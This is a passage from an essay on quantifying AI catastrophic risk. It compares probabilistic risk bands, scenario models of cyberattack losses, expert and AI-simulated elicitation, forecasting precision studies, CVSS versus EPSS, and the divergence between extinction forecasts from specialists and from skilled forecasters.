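These scores reflect a particular view of good practice. Stelling and colleagues expect companies to state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, and they did the study at SaferAI, which also develops quantitative risk models. The totals are weighted sums of judgments, so they have the weaknesses of any multi-criteria score. But the finding about undefined words doesn't depend on the weights, and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

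The best argument for capability tiers is that companies can test a capability before release, while estimates of rare catastrophes are extremely uncertain. Raman and colleagues warn that such estimates may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. But a company that picks a capability as its limit is still making a judgment about risk, without writing it down in a form that others can dispute.

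### Probabilistic risk assessment with tenfold bands

Engineers of nuclear plants and spacecraft use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could end in disaster, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the results. For a nuclear plant, they can draw on failure rates for its parts.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this is harder for AI because nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and a capable model may fail in ways its designers never listed. In their version, assessors therefore trace how a feature of the system could lead to harm in society, then place the likelihood and severity in coarse bands, for example a factor of ten wide. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report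 card.

This is close to the logarithmic risk matrix that ordered nine of the ten pairs of invented risks correctly, but here the bands keep their numbers, so people can compare a result with a cost. The table does this for the three measures, using that matrix's bands and assuming that the pandemic's band ends at $10 trillion.

| Measure against | Likelihood band | Severity band | Loss prevented ($ million a year) | Cost ($ million a year) |
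|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: hospital attack | 0.1–1 | $100 million–$1 billion | 5–500 | 5 |
| B: voice-clone fraud | 0.1–1 | $10–100 million | 0.6–60 | 5 |
| E: pandemic agent | 0.0001–0.001 | $1–10 trillion | 2–200 | 10 |

The measure against C at least breaks even wherever the true values lie within its bands, but the bands don't determine whether the other two measures do. Even the result for C is fragile, because its probability of 0.1 is exactly on the boundary between two bands. An assessor who chose the lower band would get a range of $0.5 million to $50 million.

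Bands of this width need no historical records but, as in the logarithmic matrix, assessors still have to get the order of magnitude right.

### From test scores to expected losses

A more ambitious approach is scenario modeling, which breaks one kind of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes each one. Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.

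Suppose ten groups each attack hospitals twice a year. They get into the network in half of their attempts, gain control of it in 10% of those cases, and shut it down in 10% of the cases where they gain control. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%, so 20 attempts a year lead to an average of 0.1 successful attacks. At $400 million each, the expected annual loss is $40 million, the same as C's. If AI raises the chance of the last step to 30% and attracts five more groups, the expected loss becomes $180 million.

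The model shows which step matters and where a defence would help, but it also multiplies errors. An expert who guesses twice the true value for all four quantities gets an estimate 16 times the true one.

The link between a test score and a step in an attack is the weakest part. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), no existing cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) connects specific scores to specific threats. Experts have to supply the connection by estimating how much more often a step would succeed if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses this kind of structured expert estimate for power plants.

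Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a range, a level of confidence and a reason. The experts did this twice, with a discussion in between. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges, to get a range for the total loss.

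This takes weeks or months of experts' time, so they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts to cover all nine scenarios. On the scenario that people had also estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and people's estimates of the increase in total loss were sometimes more than ten times larger than the AI's.

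Some results look like products of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to those experts giving narrower ranges than the starting estimates. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if nobody thinks the danger has fallen.

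The model also contains a ranking. One of the two benchmarks had no reliable measure of task difficulty, so the researchers had an AI order the tasks in four ways and combined the lists with a Borda count, the method that the seven judges exploited in the earlier example. Numerical estimates still have the problems of ordinal judgment if their inputs are ordinal.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. Their strongest argument for the work is that it helps experts see where they disagree. Two people who both call the hospital attack a "high" risk may not notice that one expects ten groups of attackers and the other a thousand. Writing the figures down shows them what to investigate.

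The research is still young. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method behind these models, which is meant to cover all four of the Code's named risks, but most of its testing has been on cyberattacks, where records of past damage exist. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still identified only a small number of publications as the field's foundation.

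### Do numbers beat words?

The best evidence comes from forecasting. The political scientist Friedman, who ran the survey of 100 public risks, published a test with four colleagues in 2018 called *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They took more than 888,000 forecasts of world events and rounded them to the categories that words such as "likely" stand for, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' numbers contained information that the rounding removed.

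The study probably understates the harm of using words instead of numbers for rare disasters. Forecasting tournaments usually score people by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the right probability is *p*, reporting *q* instead adds (*q* − *p*)² to the average penalty. Rounding D's probability from 0.65 to 0.75, the middle of a "likely" band of 60–90%, adds 0.01 points. Rounding E's from 0.0005 to 0.005, the middle of a 0–1% band, adds only 0.00002 points, but it multiplies E's expected loss by ten, to $5 billion a year.

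On the other hand, the forecasters were predicting events whose outcomes were known soon enough to score the forecasts. Good forecasters of elections and wars may be able to tell a 60% chance from a 65% chance, but this doesn't show that anyone can tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 20,000 for a pandemic release.

Computer security has something close to a head-to-head test of severity scores against probabilities. CVSS is the severity score that professionals applied so inconsistently, and EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In 2023 FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both, compared them as guides to which flaws to fix. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS rating of 7 or more would have meant fixing about 57% of all flaws, and would have caught about 82% of those that attackers went on to exploit. Fixing only the flaws with an EPSS probability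 of at least 10% would have meant fixing about 3% of all flaws, and would have caught about 63% of the exploited ones.

That large saving comes mainly from the data behind EPSS, not from its use of numbers. EPSS is trained on records of which flaws attackers have used, whereas CVSS was designed to rate severity. Someone could sort the EPSS probabilities into "high" and "low" at the 10% line and make the same choices. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using data, but much weaker evidence for using numbers when no data exist.

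The argument from engineering is historical, not experimental. Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment over time. Both industries also improved their equipment, training and regulation, so the change in method doesn't fully explain their safety. For AI risks, no study seems to have given similar teams the same decisions, some with categories and some with probabilities, and then checked which group chose better. Comparisons of risk matrices with calculated losses, from Cox onwards, show how categories lose information that people already have, but they can't show how well people decide when they lack that information.

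### When estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe vary so much that averaging them can mislead. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records debated for months. These were the median estimates of the chance that each cause would lead to human extinction by 2100.

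| Cause | Specialists in that risk | Skilled forecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

Any policy that depends on the size of the AI figure would look very different depending on whether a government believed the specialists or the forecasters. But AI ranks first in both columns, so a government deciding which of the three risks to study first would get the same answer from either. The specialists and forecasters disagree about the order of the other two, with specialists putting pathogens above nuclear war and forecasters putting them below. The specialists' column combines separate groups that each judged their own field, so its order may partly reflect how worried each profession tends to be.

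A ranking is more reliable than the numbers behind it when the risks are further apart than the errors in comparing them. This happens more often than you would expect from the spread of estimates, because many errors push the estimates of different risks in the same direction. A person who is too pessimistic about everything can still put three dangers in the right order.

The same reasoning applies to decisions. In the Delphi example, five experts ended up with yearly probabilities for E between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. All five ranked E above C, but all five would spend the $10 million on C and B, because the measure against E is the better choice only if E's yearly probability is above about 1 in 770. Their tenfold disagreement changes neither the ranking nor the spending decision.

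The experts' first answers were further apart, and that disagreement did matter. The expert who said 1 in 200 would have spent the money on E, while the one who said 1 in 200,000 would have ranked E below C. If the panel had reported only "E is first" after the discussion, it would have hidden how close one member had been to favoring a different budget.

A panel can often use a comparison instead of an estimate if someone first works out the probability at which the decision changes. Kaplan and Garrick's coupons suit this well. The organiser can ask each expert whether a release this year is more or less likely than drawing one marked coupon from a basket of 770, rather than asking for E's probability. An expert who couldn't defend any particular figure may still be quite sure of the answer.

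This works only if the panel knows the rest of the calculation. The 770 figure depends on the costs, on C's and B's expected losses, and on the assumption that the measure against E removes 2% of the risk. If the 2% is as uncertain as the probability, the experts have to judge whether spending $10 million would remove more than a 1-in-38,000 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar pandemic. Few people could judge that with confidence, whether they answered in words or in numbers.
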